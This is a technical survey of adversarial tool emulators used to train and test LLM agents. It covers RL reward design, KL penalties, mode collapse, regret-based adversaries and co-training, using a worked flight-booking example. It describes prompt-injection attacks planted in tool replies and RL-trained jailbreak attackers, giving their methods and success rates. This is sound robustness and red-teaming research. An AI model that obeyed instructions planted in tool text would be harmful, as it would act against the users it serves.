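# Prompted and Reinforcement-Trained Adversarial Tool Emulators for Language-Model Agents

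## Tool emulators, prompted and trained

A tool emulator is a language model that writes replies in place of real software tools. Developers use emulators to train and test language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools over several turns, for example to query a database, charge a card or change a calendar. Live tools cost money, break at inconvenient times and hold private data, and a developer usually can't have a bank's server shut down to test how an agent handles the failure. An emulator needs little more than a description of the tool, and it can produce bad replies on request. An emulator is adversarial if a developer sets it up to make the agent's task harder.

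Developers can make a tool emulator adversarial in two ways. They can prompt a model to give bad replies, leaving its weights unchanged, or they can use reinforcement learning to reward it whenever the agent fails. Training takes more compute and should find harder faults. There is only recent and mostly indirect evidence on whether it does, and on whether the faults stay varied enough to teach an agent anything general.

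### The agent's loop and a faulty reply

An agent works in a loop. At each step it reads the task and the history so far, writes a tool call or a message to the user, and adds the reply to the history. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the agent's policy as a mapping from this history to a probability distribution over next actions. The policy depends on the history because the agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. For example, it learns about an airline's seat inventory only from the text that a tool returns.

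Suppose a user asks an agent to book a direct flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen on 14 May that costs at most €200 and lands before a 15:00 meeting. The agent uses a calendar tool to check the meeting and add the flight, a search tool to find flights, and a payment tool to pay. A developer who emulates all three tools doesn't need access to a real airline, card network or calendar account. For each call, one model receives the tool's description, the history and the current call, and writes the text that the real tool might have returned.

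Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) built a similar emulator in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. The emulator's prompt contains the tool specifications, the expected reply format, the interaction so far and one reference run, and the emulator returns tool outputs or error messages. In their airline example, the agent requests a customer's details, a call that does not appear in the reference run. The emulator reasons about what profile would fit the reservation, then generates one with an address, a date of birth and a stored credit card.

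Some emulators also receive information that the agent lacks. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed 8-billion-parameter model emulates the tools. Its prompt includes the user's underlying intent, which the agent has to infer from the conversation. An adversarial emulator given the €200 limit, for example, could return a wrong price just below it.

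Suppose, then, that on 9 May the search tool returns this:

```
{"flight": "XY412", "depart": "08:10", "arrive": "13:00",
 "price_eur": 139, "price_as_of": "2 May"}
```

The reply is correctly formatted and the flight exists, but the price is a week old and the seat now costs €231. An agent that trusts the reply overspends or promises the user a fare that is no longer available. It can avoid this by reading the date field and searching again. If it misses the date, it can still catch the mistake by comparing the payment tool's amount with the user's limit before confirming.

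According to *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), an agent can see a timeout and work around it, but it takes a wrong value in the expected format as fact. Visible errors are also easier to handle because they have more or less standard repairs. In *PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents on examples of recovery, the agent pauses and retries after a temporary server failure, sends a new query or switches tools after a malformed reply, and stops and explains why when a permission error persists.

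Emulators also produce unintended faults. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested models as emulators on 400 samples from 167 tool environments. Their accuracy was near perfect on calls that change nothing but collapsed on calls that must update several state variables at once. A payment that should reduce the card balance, issue a ticket and take a seat off sale would be one such call. Even an emulator with benign instructions may therefore confuse an agent, so a measurement of adversarial strength has to account for the rate of unintended faults.

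### The two definitions

An emulator defines a probability distribution over replies, E(reply | instructions, tool description, history, call; φ), where φ are the model's weights. In a prompted emulator, φ is fixed, and a developer steers the replies only through the instructions and other text in the context. In a trained emulator, reinforcement learning updates φ based on how well the agent performs.

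Some simulators have been trained but are not trained emulators in this sense. The simulator in *GTM* (2025) learned to mimic real tools, and the one in *ParaAgent* (2026) drew on 241,949 real request-response pairs. Both were designed for fidelity, and their training does not use the agent's failures. *GenEnv* (2025) comes closer to qualifying. Its environment model learns from the agent's recent performance, but it is rewarded for hitting a target range of difficulty rather than for causing as many failures as possible, and it writes whole tasks, whereas a tool emulator writes single replies.

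An emulator with fixed weights can still return a different set of flights each time it receives the same search call, because a language model samples its output. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) treats this as a defect and controls it by putting a memory of earlier calls into the emulator's prompt, so that equivalent calls get consistent answers. Replies also depend on the history. If it shows the agent recovering from a timeout, a prompted emulator can return a stale fare on the next call without any change to its weights. The weights determine the distribution of replies for a given context, and a developer can change the context as often as she likes.

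### From a list of faults to co-training

The contrast between prompted and trained hides a scale of adaptivity with at least five steps on it.

The simplest approach is a scripted list of faults, which needs no language model. *I-PTC* (2026) specifies which method fails and on which call. For example, the first request for a payment history returns a retryable error and the second succeeds, and nothing in the agent's prompt reveals the fault. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logs 177,700 tool returns, sorts the 24,510 errors among them into eight families and injects them at random. A scripted fault has no effect if the agent never calls the affected tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the faults aimed at one particular tool took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. Scripted faults can also sharply reduce an agent's performance. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give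 each tool call a 60% chance of a clean reply and otherwise draw from nine failure types, with at most five random failures per episode. On one set of 254 airline tasks, this cut the pass rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 65.7% to 37.0%. The setting is deliberately severe, but it provides a baseline for more sophisticated adversaries to beat.

A prompted emulator can also react to the history, for example by returning the stale fare only after the agent has settled on a flight, or by returning a calendar entry that contradicts an earlier one. The standard example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues present in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*.

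The emulator's context can also include a record of where the agent failed in earlier runs, which lets the emulator adapt from one run to the next without any change to its weights. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) applies this mechanism to robot-style navigation. Its method gives a language model successful and failed episodes side by side and has it propose features that distinguish them. It then discards the features that fail a validation test and generates new environments around the rest. For the flight agent, the resulting note might read "rarely checks the date of a fare". Tang and colleagues adapt the emulator using much less information, the agent's average reward. Their difficulty level, which might run from 1 to 100, rises by 3 when that average exceeds 0.5 and falls by 3 when it drops below 0. The level controls the number of tools, the clarity of the user's request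 and the strictness of the marking. They aim to keep the task learnable, so the emulator adapts to the agent without being especially adversarial.

In the fourth step, the first that updates any weights, a developer freezes the agent and trains the emulator against it. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this as common practice in industry and research on prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. The developer first runs an automated attacker offline against the base agent and collects the attacks that work, then trains the agent on them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) follows the same two stages. The weakness of this approach is that the attacker is fitted to the base agent, which changes as soon as the second stage begins.

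Co-training removes the delay by updating the attacker and the agent in the same training run. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an attacker writes a user query, tool definitions and the replies that the tools will return, and an agent attempts the task several times. A judge model gives the agent +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for doing the legitimate part of the job, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average score. The attacker adapts across training, but because it writes the tool replies before the agent starts, it cannot respond to what the agent does during an attempt, whereas a plain prompted emulator can. The method therefore does not measure how well an adversary reacts within an attempt.

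### How reinforcement learning changes an emulator

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. An adversarial emulator's outputs are tool replies, and the simplest reward is 1 when the agent fails its task and 0 when it succeeds.

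A raw score means little by itself, because some calls offer easier openings than others. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older algorithm, deals with this by comparing like with like. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward of one output, A is that output's advantage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the emulator writes four replies to the flight agent's search call, all from the same history, and the agent continues the task from each.

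| Emulated reply | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit error | Waits, searches again, books correctly | 0 | −0.58 |
| Truncated flight list | Repeats the query, books correctly | 0 | −0.58 |
| Week-old fare | Pays more than the user's limit | 1 | +1.73 |
| Empty result | Tries a second search, books correctly | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training raises the probability of the week-old fare in this context and lowers the probability of the other three outputs. If the agent had recovered from all four outputs, or failed on all four, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the group would provide nothing to learn from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of the update is proportional to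 √(k(G−k))/G, where k of the G outputs scored 1. That factor is 0.43 when one of four outputs scores 1, 0.5 when two do, and 0 when none or all do.

Such silent groups are common. If each output succeeds with probability p, a group of G outputs is silent with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With groups of eight, an emulator that breaks the agent 5% of the time wastes about 66% of its groups, while one that breaks it 50% of the time wastes less than 1%. Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. *DAPO* (2025) filters these groups out and samples more until the batch is full. This restores the signal, but for an emulator every extra sample requires another agent run. The agent's training has the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that when the agent always gets the same low score on a task, the attacker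 earns a high reward but the agent learns nothing, so they give more weight to tasks on which the agent's results vary.

If nothing constrained it, repeating the update in the table would eventually make the emulator return almost nothing but week-old fares. A KL penalty discourages this by penalizing the model for moving away from a reference distribution, usually that of the model before training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the emulator began by choosing each of the four replies 25% of the time and now picks the stale fare 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, the divergence is 0.80. If it picks the stale fare every time, the divergence is 1.39. The trainer multiplies the divergence by a chosen coefficient and subtracts the product from the objective, so a small coefficient does little to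 discourage narrowing. Real systems compute this token by token, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that standard GRPO includes the term in its loss. When Chen and colleagues trained an agent, rather than an emulator, without the penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the policy's repetition rate passed 80%.

### Ordinary faults and planted instructions

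A stale fare is an ordinary fault with no attacker behind it. The agent should notice the problem, then retry, switch tools, or admit that it can't complete the task. If a search result contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger, that instruction is malicious, and the agent should ignore it and continue with the booking. An agent can get very good at refusing instructions in tool text without getting any better at noticing faults such as out-of-date fares.

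*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers some evidence that agents can be good at resisting injected instructions but poor at noticing bad data. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on twelve fault types, with ten scenarios for each. The agents averaged ten out of ten when instructions were injected into tool replies, 7.8 when a reply tried to get user data sent out, 5.0 with stale data, and 4.2 with a silently empty result. In one stale-data scenario, the tool returned India's 2011 census count instead of a current figure, and three of the five agents presented it as current even though the year was visible. The samples are small and the models are older. The injected instructions also came from a fixed set that nobody had optimized against the agents, so the perfect score does not show that injection is solved. These limits cast less doubt on the agents' weakness with stale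 and empty data.

Nearly all experiments with trained attackers study planted instructions or jailbreaks. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes its target fail, as judged by a stated test. These rates don't carry over to ordinary faults such as timeouts, because the test is often whether the agent obeyed an instruction, and a timeout contains none. Findings about the training method, such as how fast a reward narrows an attacker's output, have a fair chance of carrying over.

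### What a fair comparison holds constant

Model size can outweigh every other difference between attackers. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter web agent, before any robustness training, against two kinds of attacker. The agent completed an average of 48.07% of its tasks against three attackers trained from the same small model with reinforcement learning, and 23.00% against Kimi-K3, a frontier model that was prompted to attack but not trained for it. The attackers differ so much in size that this 25-point gap supports no conclusion about training.

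Access to the agent's history varies just as widely. The attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* sees the full transcript and whether the user's task still succeeded. At test time, the attacker in *AdvSim2Real* sees the current page and the agent's chosen action at each step, while the attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* finishes writing before the agent acts. Comparing a prompted emulator that has the whole history in its context with a trained one that doesn't would measure the effect of the history more than the effect of training.

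Trained and prompted emulators should also be compared using the same number of agent runs, since each run is a chance to learn what makes the agent fail. If one emulator trains on 10,000 runs, the prompted one should get 10,000 runs to try replies, record which ones worked and add that record to its prompt. Comparing a trained emulator with a single unchanged prompt omits the third step of the scale, which is probably the strongest method that keeps the weights fixed.

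Both agents should be tested on the same faults, and those faults should come from neither emulator. Otherwise each agent will look good against the emulator it was trained with. The faults also have to leave the task solvable. An emulator that blocks every way to get a ticket gets a perfect score, but the agent learns nothing about recovery. Chen and colleagues handle this by fixing in advance whether an episode calls for a retry, a switch of tools or an honest stop, whereas Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check whether a task remains feasible after an injection.

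The agent in *AdvSim2Real* completed 74.89% of its tasks with no attacker present, so rewarding the attacker for every failure would have rewarded it on about a quarter of the tasks even if its attacks had no effect. Hashmi and colleagues therefore replay a successful run, insert the attack at a chosen step, and reward the attacker only if the run then fails. Mazumder and Lia apply the same idea to testing. They replay cached tool replies and alter exactly one, so they can trace a change in the outcome to that reply.

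*AgentSafeEvo* meets several of these conditions. It uses the same 8-billion-parameter model for attacker and agent, and it includes a baseline in which the attacker stays frozen while the agent trains. But the frozen attacker had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on roughly 20,000 example tasks, half of them adversarial. The baseline therefore isolates the effect of continuing to update the attacker, but does not show how well a model given only a good prompt would have done.

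## What theory predicts when an emulator is rewarded for agent failure

In the simplest case the agent stays frozen and the emulator earns 1 for each run that the agent fails. Write π(f) for the probability that the emulator returns fault f in a given context, and r(f) for the share of runs in which the agent fails after receiving f. The emulator's expected reward is

J(π) = Σ π(f) r(f)

The emulator's score is an average of the agent's failure rates, weighted by how often each fault appears. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so the emulator scores highest when it returns the most damaging fault every time. Variety adds nothing to the score, so if two faults tie for the most damaging, every split between them scores the same, including always returning just one of them.

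### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the answer. With π₀ for the emulator's distribution before training and β for the penalty's coefficient, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(f) r(f) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best distribution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(f) to zero:

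r(f) − β (log(π(f)/π₀(f)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(f) gives

π*(f) = π₀(f) exp(r(f)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each fault keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the damage it does. For a finite set of actions with rewards between 0 and 1, which is the setting here, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that this optimum is unique. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

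The r(f) in the exponent has to be an average over many runs, since the same fault sometimes breaks the agent and sometimes doesn't. The emulator chooses its reply but can't control the randomness in the agent's behavior. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example of the error this averaging avoids, in which a single forced action is followed by a fair coin toss for a reward of 0 or 1. The true value is 0.5 under any policy, but a formula that reweights whole runs by their outcomes gives 0.93 at β = 0.1 because it treats the coin toss as something the policy can control.

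The table gives illustrative base probabilities and failure rates for the four faulty replies to the flight agent's search call. The last three columns show what the emulator returns after training with a moderate penalty, after training with a weak penalty, and if it samples each fault in proportion to its failure rate.

| Fault | Base probability | Failure rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | In proportion to failure rate |
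|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit error | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Truncated flight list | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.08 | under 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Week-old fare | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Empty result | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.375 |

The untrained emulator makes the agent fail 33% of the time. That rises to 52% at β = 0.1 and to just under 60% at β = 0.02, which is the most that any mixture of these faults can achieve. The weaker penalty therefore adds about seven percentage points of failure but removes nearly all of the variety in the faults.

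It helps to look at the ratio between two faults, because Z cancels:

π*(f)/π*(g) = (π₀(f)/π₀(g)) × exp((r(f) − r(g))/β)

The empty result starts out half as frequent as the week-old fare but makes the agent fail slightly more often, at a rate of 0.6 against 0.5. That gap multiplies the odds of the empty result relative to the week-old fare by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. The multiplier depends on the gap in failure rates relative to β, so a trainer who wants the emulator to keep using two faults has to set β no smaller than roughly the difference between their failure rates. The trainer usually doesn't know that difference in advance.

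The same formula limits how much training can increase the frequency of a rare fault. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the odds between two faults can change by a factor of at most exp(10), or about 22,000. A fault that the untrained emulator returns once in a billion calls would still appear only about twice in 100,000, even if it always broke the agent and every other fault were harmless. A smaller β allows a larger change, but a run of 10,000 calls would almost certainly never produce the fault, and so never reward it. Describing the fault in the prompt can make it common immediately.

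A developer who knew the four failure rates wouldn't need reinforcement learning. She could pick the fault type at random, with any probabilities she liked, and name it in the emulator's prompt. About 100 runs per fault would estimate each rate with a standard error of five percentage points or less. In theory, training could help because the harm a fault does depends on context. A week-old fare may do little harm at the start of a conversation but a lot once the agent has settled on a flight, and there are far too many possible conversation histories to measure one by one. A trained network might generalize across them, but the formula doesn't predict whether it would do so better than a prompted model with a record of past failures.

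### How well the penalty protects variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents a generator from collapsing, because if the base model gives every action some probability, so does the penalized optimum. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is weak. At β = 0.02, the rate-limit error in the table keeps a probability of about eight in a billion, so an agent would encounter it about once in 120 million calls.

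Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, are much more pessimistic. They locate the cause of collapse in the objective, where others blame poor exploration or weak regularization. Their theorem covers a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, trained by exact gradient ascent on expected reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

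d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Probability multiplies advantage, so an outcome that is already common gets a bigger push than an equally good rare one.

In the four-fault example the average reward starts at 0.33. The week-old fare has an advantage of 0.17 and a push of 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034. The empty result has a larger advantage, 0.27, but a smaller push, 0.027, because it is half as common. Training therefore at first favours the week-old fare, the less damaging of the two. These initial values don't decide which outcome wins here, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues say. Once the average failure rate passes 0.5, the week-old fare's advantage turns negative, the empty result overtakes it, and exact training still ends at the most damaging fault.

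Real training relies on samples, so the detour could become permanent. A group of eight replies contains no empty result 43% of the time when that fault has a probability of 0.1, and 92% of the time when its probability has fallen to 0.01. An emulator can easily settle on an adequate fault because it no longer samples the better one.

The paper's abstract overstates the theorem by calling collapse inevitable regardless of entropy regularization. A regularized objective is no longer plain expected reward, and the closed form above shows that with a KL penalty the optimum stays spread out if β is large enough. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

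Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the multiplier. Training can then settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, as in the last column of the table. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Standard GRPO with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) pursue the same proportional target for attackers that write jailbreaks.

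Sampling tool replies in proportion to reward has two problems. The formula ignores base probabilities, so a garbled reply that no real tool would send gets as much weight as a plausible one with the same failure rate. Someone also has to decide what counts as one outcome. Two stale fares with different prices are different strings, and if each string counts separately, the fault with the most possible wordings will dominate the samples.

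### The permanent outage

Every fault so far has left the agent a way to succeed, but in a permanent outage every search call fails and no other tool can find a flight, so the agent always fails to book. If the untrained emulator returns this outage 1% of the time, with the other base probabilities scaled by 0.99, then at β = 0.1 the outage makes up about 74% of the trained emulator's replies. Sampling in proportion to failure rate lowers its share to 38%, which is still more than any other fault.

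The agent can't learn to book from this, since no GRPO group gives a learning signal and about three quarters of its runs are wasted. This problem arises when the success test checks only whether the agent bought a ticket. If the test gives credit for stopping and telling the user that the search is down, as Chen and colleagues do for faults that call for an honest stop, the agent can pass and the outage becomes useful training.

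### Regret against a second agent

Researchers encountered this problem in simulated mazes years before anyone trained language models to emulate tools. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to place the walls, the goal and the agent's starting position. When the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's score, it could maximize that reward by walling off the goal.

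Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = second agent's return − trained agent's return

An impossible maze gives both agents zero, so the adversary gets no reward for it. To score well, the adversary has to find mazes that the second agent solves and the trained agent doesn't. If the agents also earn a bonus for speed, the easiest such maze gives the highest regret, because the second agent finishes it fastest. As the trained agent masters easy mazes, the adversary has to move on to harder ones.

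Dennis and colleagues prove two results about this reward. The first applies to tasks where every outcome is a clear success or a clear failure, and the gap between the two is wider than the spread within either. In such tasks, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a policy that minimizes its worst-case regret does too. The second is that the trained agent minimizes its worst-case regret at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, provided that the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best response. Neither result guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that learning among several agents may not converge.

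The experiments fit the theory. In a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the plain adversary and none for agents trained on randomly placed walls. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the plain adversary's agents in none. On a simulated hopping robot, once the researchers lifted the limits on the plain adversary's strength, it drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, with five random seeds and ten trials per maze for each seed, so the results are better evidence for the argument about incentives than for how much a language-model agent would gain.

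To reduce noise, PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the trained agent's average score from the best score in several runs of the second agent. Suppose both agents are identical and recover from a fault half the time. The best of four runs succeeds with probability 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.44. It is zero for faults that both agents always survive or never survive. The estimate therefore partly rewards the emulator for faults of middling difficulty, even when the second agent is no stronger.

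### A reward that peaks at 50 percent

*GenEnv* aims at middling difficulty directly and needs only one agent. Its simulator writes several variations of a task, the agent attempts them, and the observed success rate p̂ determines the simulator's reward:

R = exp(−κ (p̂ − α)²)

The target α is 0.5, and κ sets how sharply the reward falls on either side. The paper writes κ as β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Tasks the agent always solves get the same low reward as tasks it never solves.

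The justification in *GenEnv* is that tasks of intermediate difficulty carry the strongest learning signal. The paper derives this from the expected size of the agent's gradient. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each run changes the weights by (r − p)S, where r is the run's reward of 0 or 1, p is the agent's true success rate on that kind of task, and S is a vector in the direction that makes the agent's sampled action more likely. The expected square of r − p is p(1−p), the variance of r. If the average squared length of S lies between two positive constants both after successes and after failures, the expected squared size of the update lies between those constants times p(1−p). The factor p(1−p) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 0.5.

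The assumption matters because the constants may differ from task to task, and then the bound can't be used to tell which task gives the larger update. For an agent with a single adjustable number that sets its success rate p through a logistic curve, the expected squared update is 0.0625 when p is 0.5 and 0.083 when p is 0.2, so it doesn't peak at one half. Much of that squared size is noise, though. The average update is exactly p(1−p), which does peak at one half, as does Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of GRPO updates. The target of 0.5 is therefore sensible, but for a somewhat different reason from the one given in the proposition.

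The simulator also has to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. *GenEnv* bounds the chance of ranking two kinds of task in the wrong order by 4 exp(−(2/9) d² n), where n is the number of attempts at each and d is the difference in how far their success rates lie from the target. The success rate for the week-old fare is exactly on target and the rate for the empty result is 0.1 away, so getting the bound under 5% takes almost 2,000 attempts at each. The bound is loose and real comparisons need fewer, but four or eight attempts are too few to tell these two faults apart. They are usually enough to tell both from a permanent outage, which is the most important distinction.

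We can see how the three rewards differ by adding the outage to the example and assuming that a more capable reference agent fails at the rates in the third column. The remaining columns give the emulator's optimum under each reward, with β = 0.1 throughout and κ = 10 for the bell-shaped reward.

| Fault | Agent fails | Reference agent fails | Reward for failure | Reward for regret | Bell-shaped reward |
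|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| Truncated flight list | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Week-old fare | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Empty result | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Permanent outage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Regret and the bell-shaped reward both eliminate the outage, but neither produces variety. Each puts at least three quarters of the probability on the week-old fare, because any reward concentrates the emulator on whatever scores highest. They do change how long the concentration lasts. Once the agent learns to check dates as reliably as the reference agent, regret on the week-old fare falls to zero and the truncated list becomes the most common reply, at 59%. The agent sees faults one at a time in a sensible order, which is a problem only if it forgets what it learned from earlier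 ones.

### When both sides learn

Forgetting becomes more serious when emulator and agent train together. Suppose the search tool returns "no seats available" for a flight that has seats. The cause is either a brief outage at the airline or stale data, and the reply looks the same in both cases. The agent can afford one more call. It can wait and retry the same tool, which works if the outage has passed but otherwise returns the same stale data. Or it can immediately cross-check with another tool, which has fresh data but depends on the same airline server and fails during an outage. The emulator's reward is 1 when the agent fails:

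| | Agent retries | Agent cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | 0 | 1 |
| Stale data | 1 | 0 |

If the agent always retries, the emulator's best response is to return stale data. The agent's best response to stale data is to cross-check, and the emulator's best response to cross-checking is an outage. The agent does best against outages by retrying, so the cycle repeats, even though each change improves that side's result against the other's current strategy. An agent saved at the end of training would either retry or cross-check, depending on when training stopped.

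The game does have an equilibrium. If the emulator chooses the outage with probability q, retrying fails with probability 1 − q and cross-checking fails with probability q. These are equal at q = 0.5, where the agent can do no better than to mix as well, and it fails half the time. A prompted emulator could supply that mixture without training if the developer tossed a coin before each episode and put the result in the emulator's instructions.

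She would have to know the right mixture, though, and it isn't always even. Suppose cross-checking during an outage fails only half the time. The emulator's equilibrium is now two thirds outages and one third stale data, so the less damaging fault appears more often. If she used an even mixture instead, an agent that always cross-checks would fail in 25% of episodes and one that always retries would fail in 50%. Training would then favour cross-checking alone, and the agent would never learn to retry. To find the right mixture, she would need to know how often each habit fails against each fault, and these rates shift as the agent changes.

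A KL penalty on both sides reduces the swings but doesn't necessarily end them. Suppose each side in the even game has an even split as its reference distribution and jumps to its penalized optimum against the other's current play. The alternation converges only if the penalty weight β is above 0.5. At β = 0.1, both sides still swing between near-certain choices. Real training takes small steps, so 0.5 isn't a threshold to aim for, but the example shows that a penalized game can have a stable solution that alternating updates never reach.

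### Computing the mixture

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, calculate a mixture from measured results. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the environments and the policies that act in them as Python programs, for grid mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. The method keeps every environment and policy it has produced, runs each policy in each environment for 100 episodes, and enters the success rates m in a matrix. It then solves for the mixture of policies with the best worst case:

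p* = argmax over p of min over j of Σ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of using policy i and j ranges over the environments. The environment designer proposes several modifications of the latest environment and keeps the one on which this mixture does worst. The policy designer writes a new policy for that environment, and the cycle repeats. The adversary is therefore a prompted one that adapts through selection and memory.

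Sygkounas and colleagues compared the equilibrium mixture with two simpler alternatives: using only the latest policy and sampling evenly from all policies. As the archive grew, the latest policy performed worse on earlier environments, while the equilibrium mixture continued to perform well. In an unseen driving town, the mixture scored 0.71, the latest policy 0.62 and even sampling 0.13. With only two seeds and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, the gap between the mixture and the latest policy is weak evidence that the mixture is better. On three unseen grid mazes, the mixture and the latest policy succeeded every time, while even sampling scored between 0.62 and 0.86.

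The even split does poorly, which matters for anyone who plans to train against historical opponents. Suppose the archive for the airline game holds two policies that retry and one that cross-checks. Sampling the three evenly gives retrying two thirds of the weight, so the mixture succeeds against stale data only a third of the time. Duplicates don't affect the equilibrium calculation, which gives retrying and cross-checking half the weight each.

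*COvolve*'s adversary minimizes the agent's success, which on its own would reward impossible environments. The paper prevents this with hand-written helper functions that ensure feasibility, and suggests regret as a more principled replacement. The worst-case guarantee covers only the environments in the archive. Using the method for a language-model agent would require storing many sets of weights and testing every agent against every emulator, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rounds.

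### Games that are not zero-sum

All of this assumes a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that this is the wrong model for training an attacker and a defender. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and the defender answers it. A good defender deflects the harmful requests and helps with the rest. With a zero-sum reward, the attacker could win too easily by provoking gibberish, which is neither a deflection nor a useful answer, and a defender trained against that attacker would learn little about real attacks.

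AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A judge model rejects rewrites that change the meaning of the request. The attacker can then succeed only by making a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful.

A tool emulator could use the same idea. It would earn a reward after a recoverable fault only if the agent gives up, and after an unrecoverable fault only if the agent continues or claims success. Scrambling every reply would no longer earn a reward unless it caused one of these errors. The permanent outage would no longer earn one automatically, because the emulator would get nothing if the agent reported the outage honestly.

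Paulus and colleagues also claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They treat the defender's policy as a table with a separate row for every possible input. Each row has a unique KL-penalized optimum, which they argue doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that input. The attacker's optimum against that fixed table is also unique. But they write the defender's optimum as a function of the original request and its type, and the defender sees only the rewritten text. If the same text can come from a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker produces it from each. The flight agent that reads "no seats available" without knowing the cause faces the same problem. Real networks also share weights across inputs, so an update for one input changes the answers to others.

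The experiments suggest that stability isn't guaranteed. Full AdvGame training reduced the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. By default, both sides generate their training text from a running average of their recent weights. Without that averaging, the attack success rate was 49.5%. Averaging is one way to damp the swings in the airline game, but the experiment doesn't show that cycling caused the difference.

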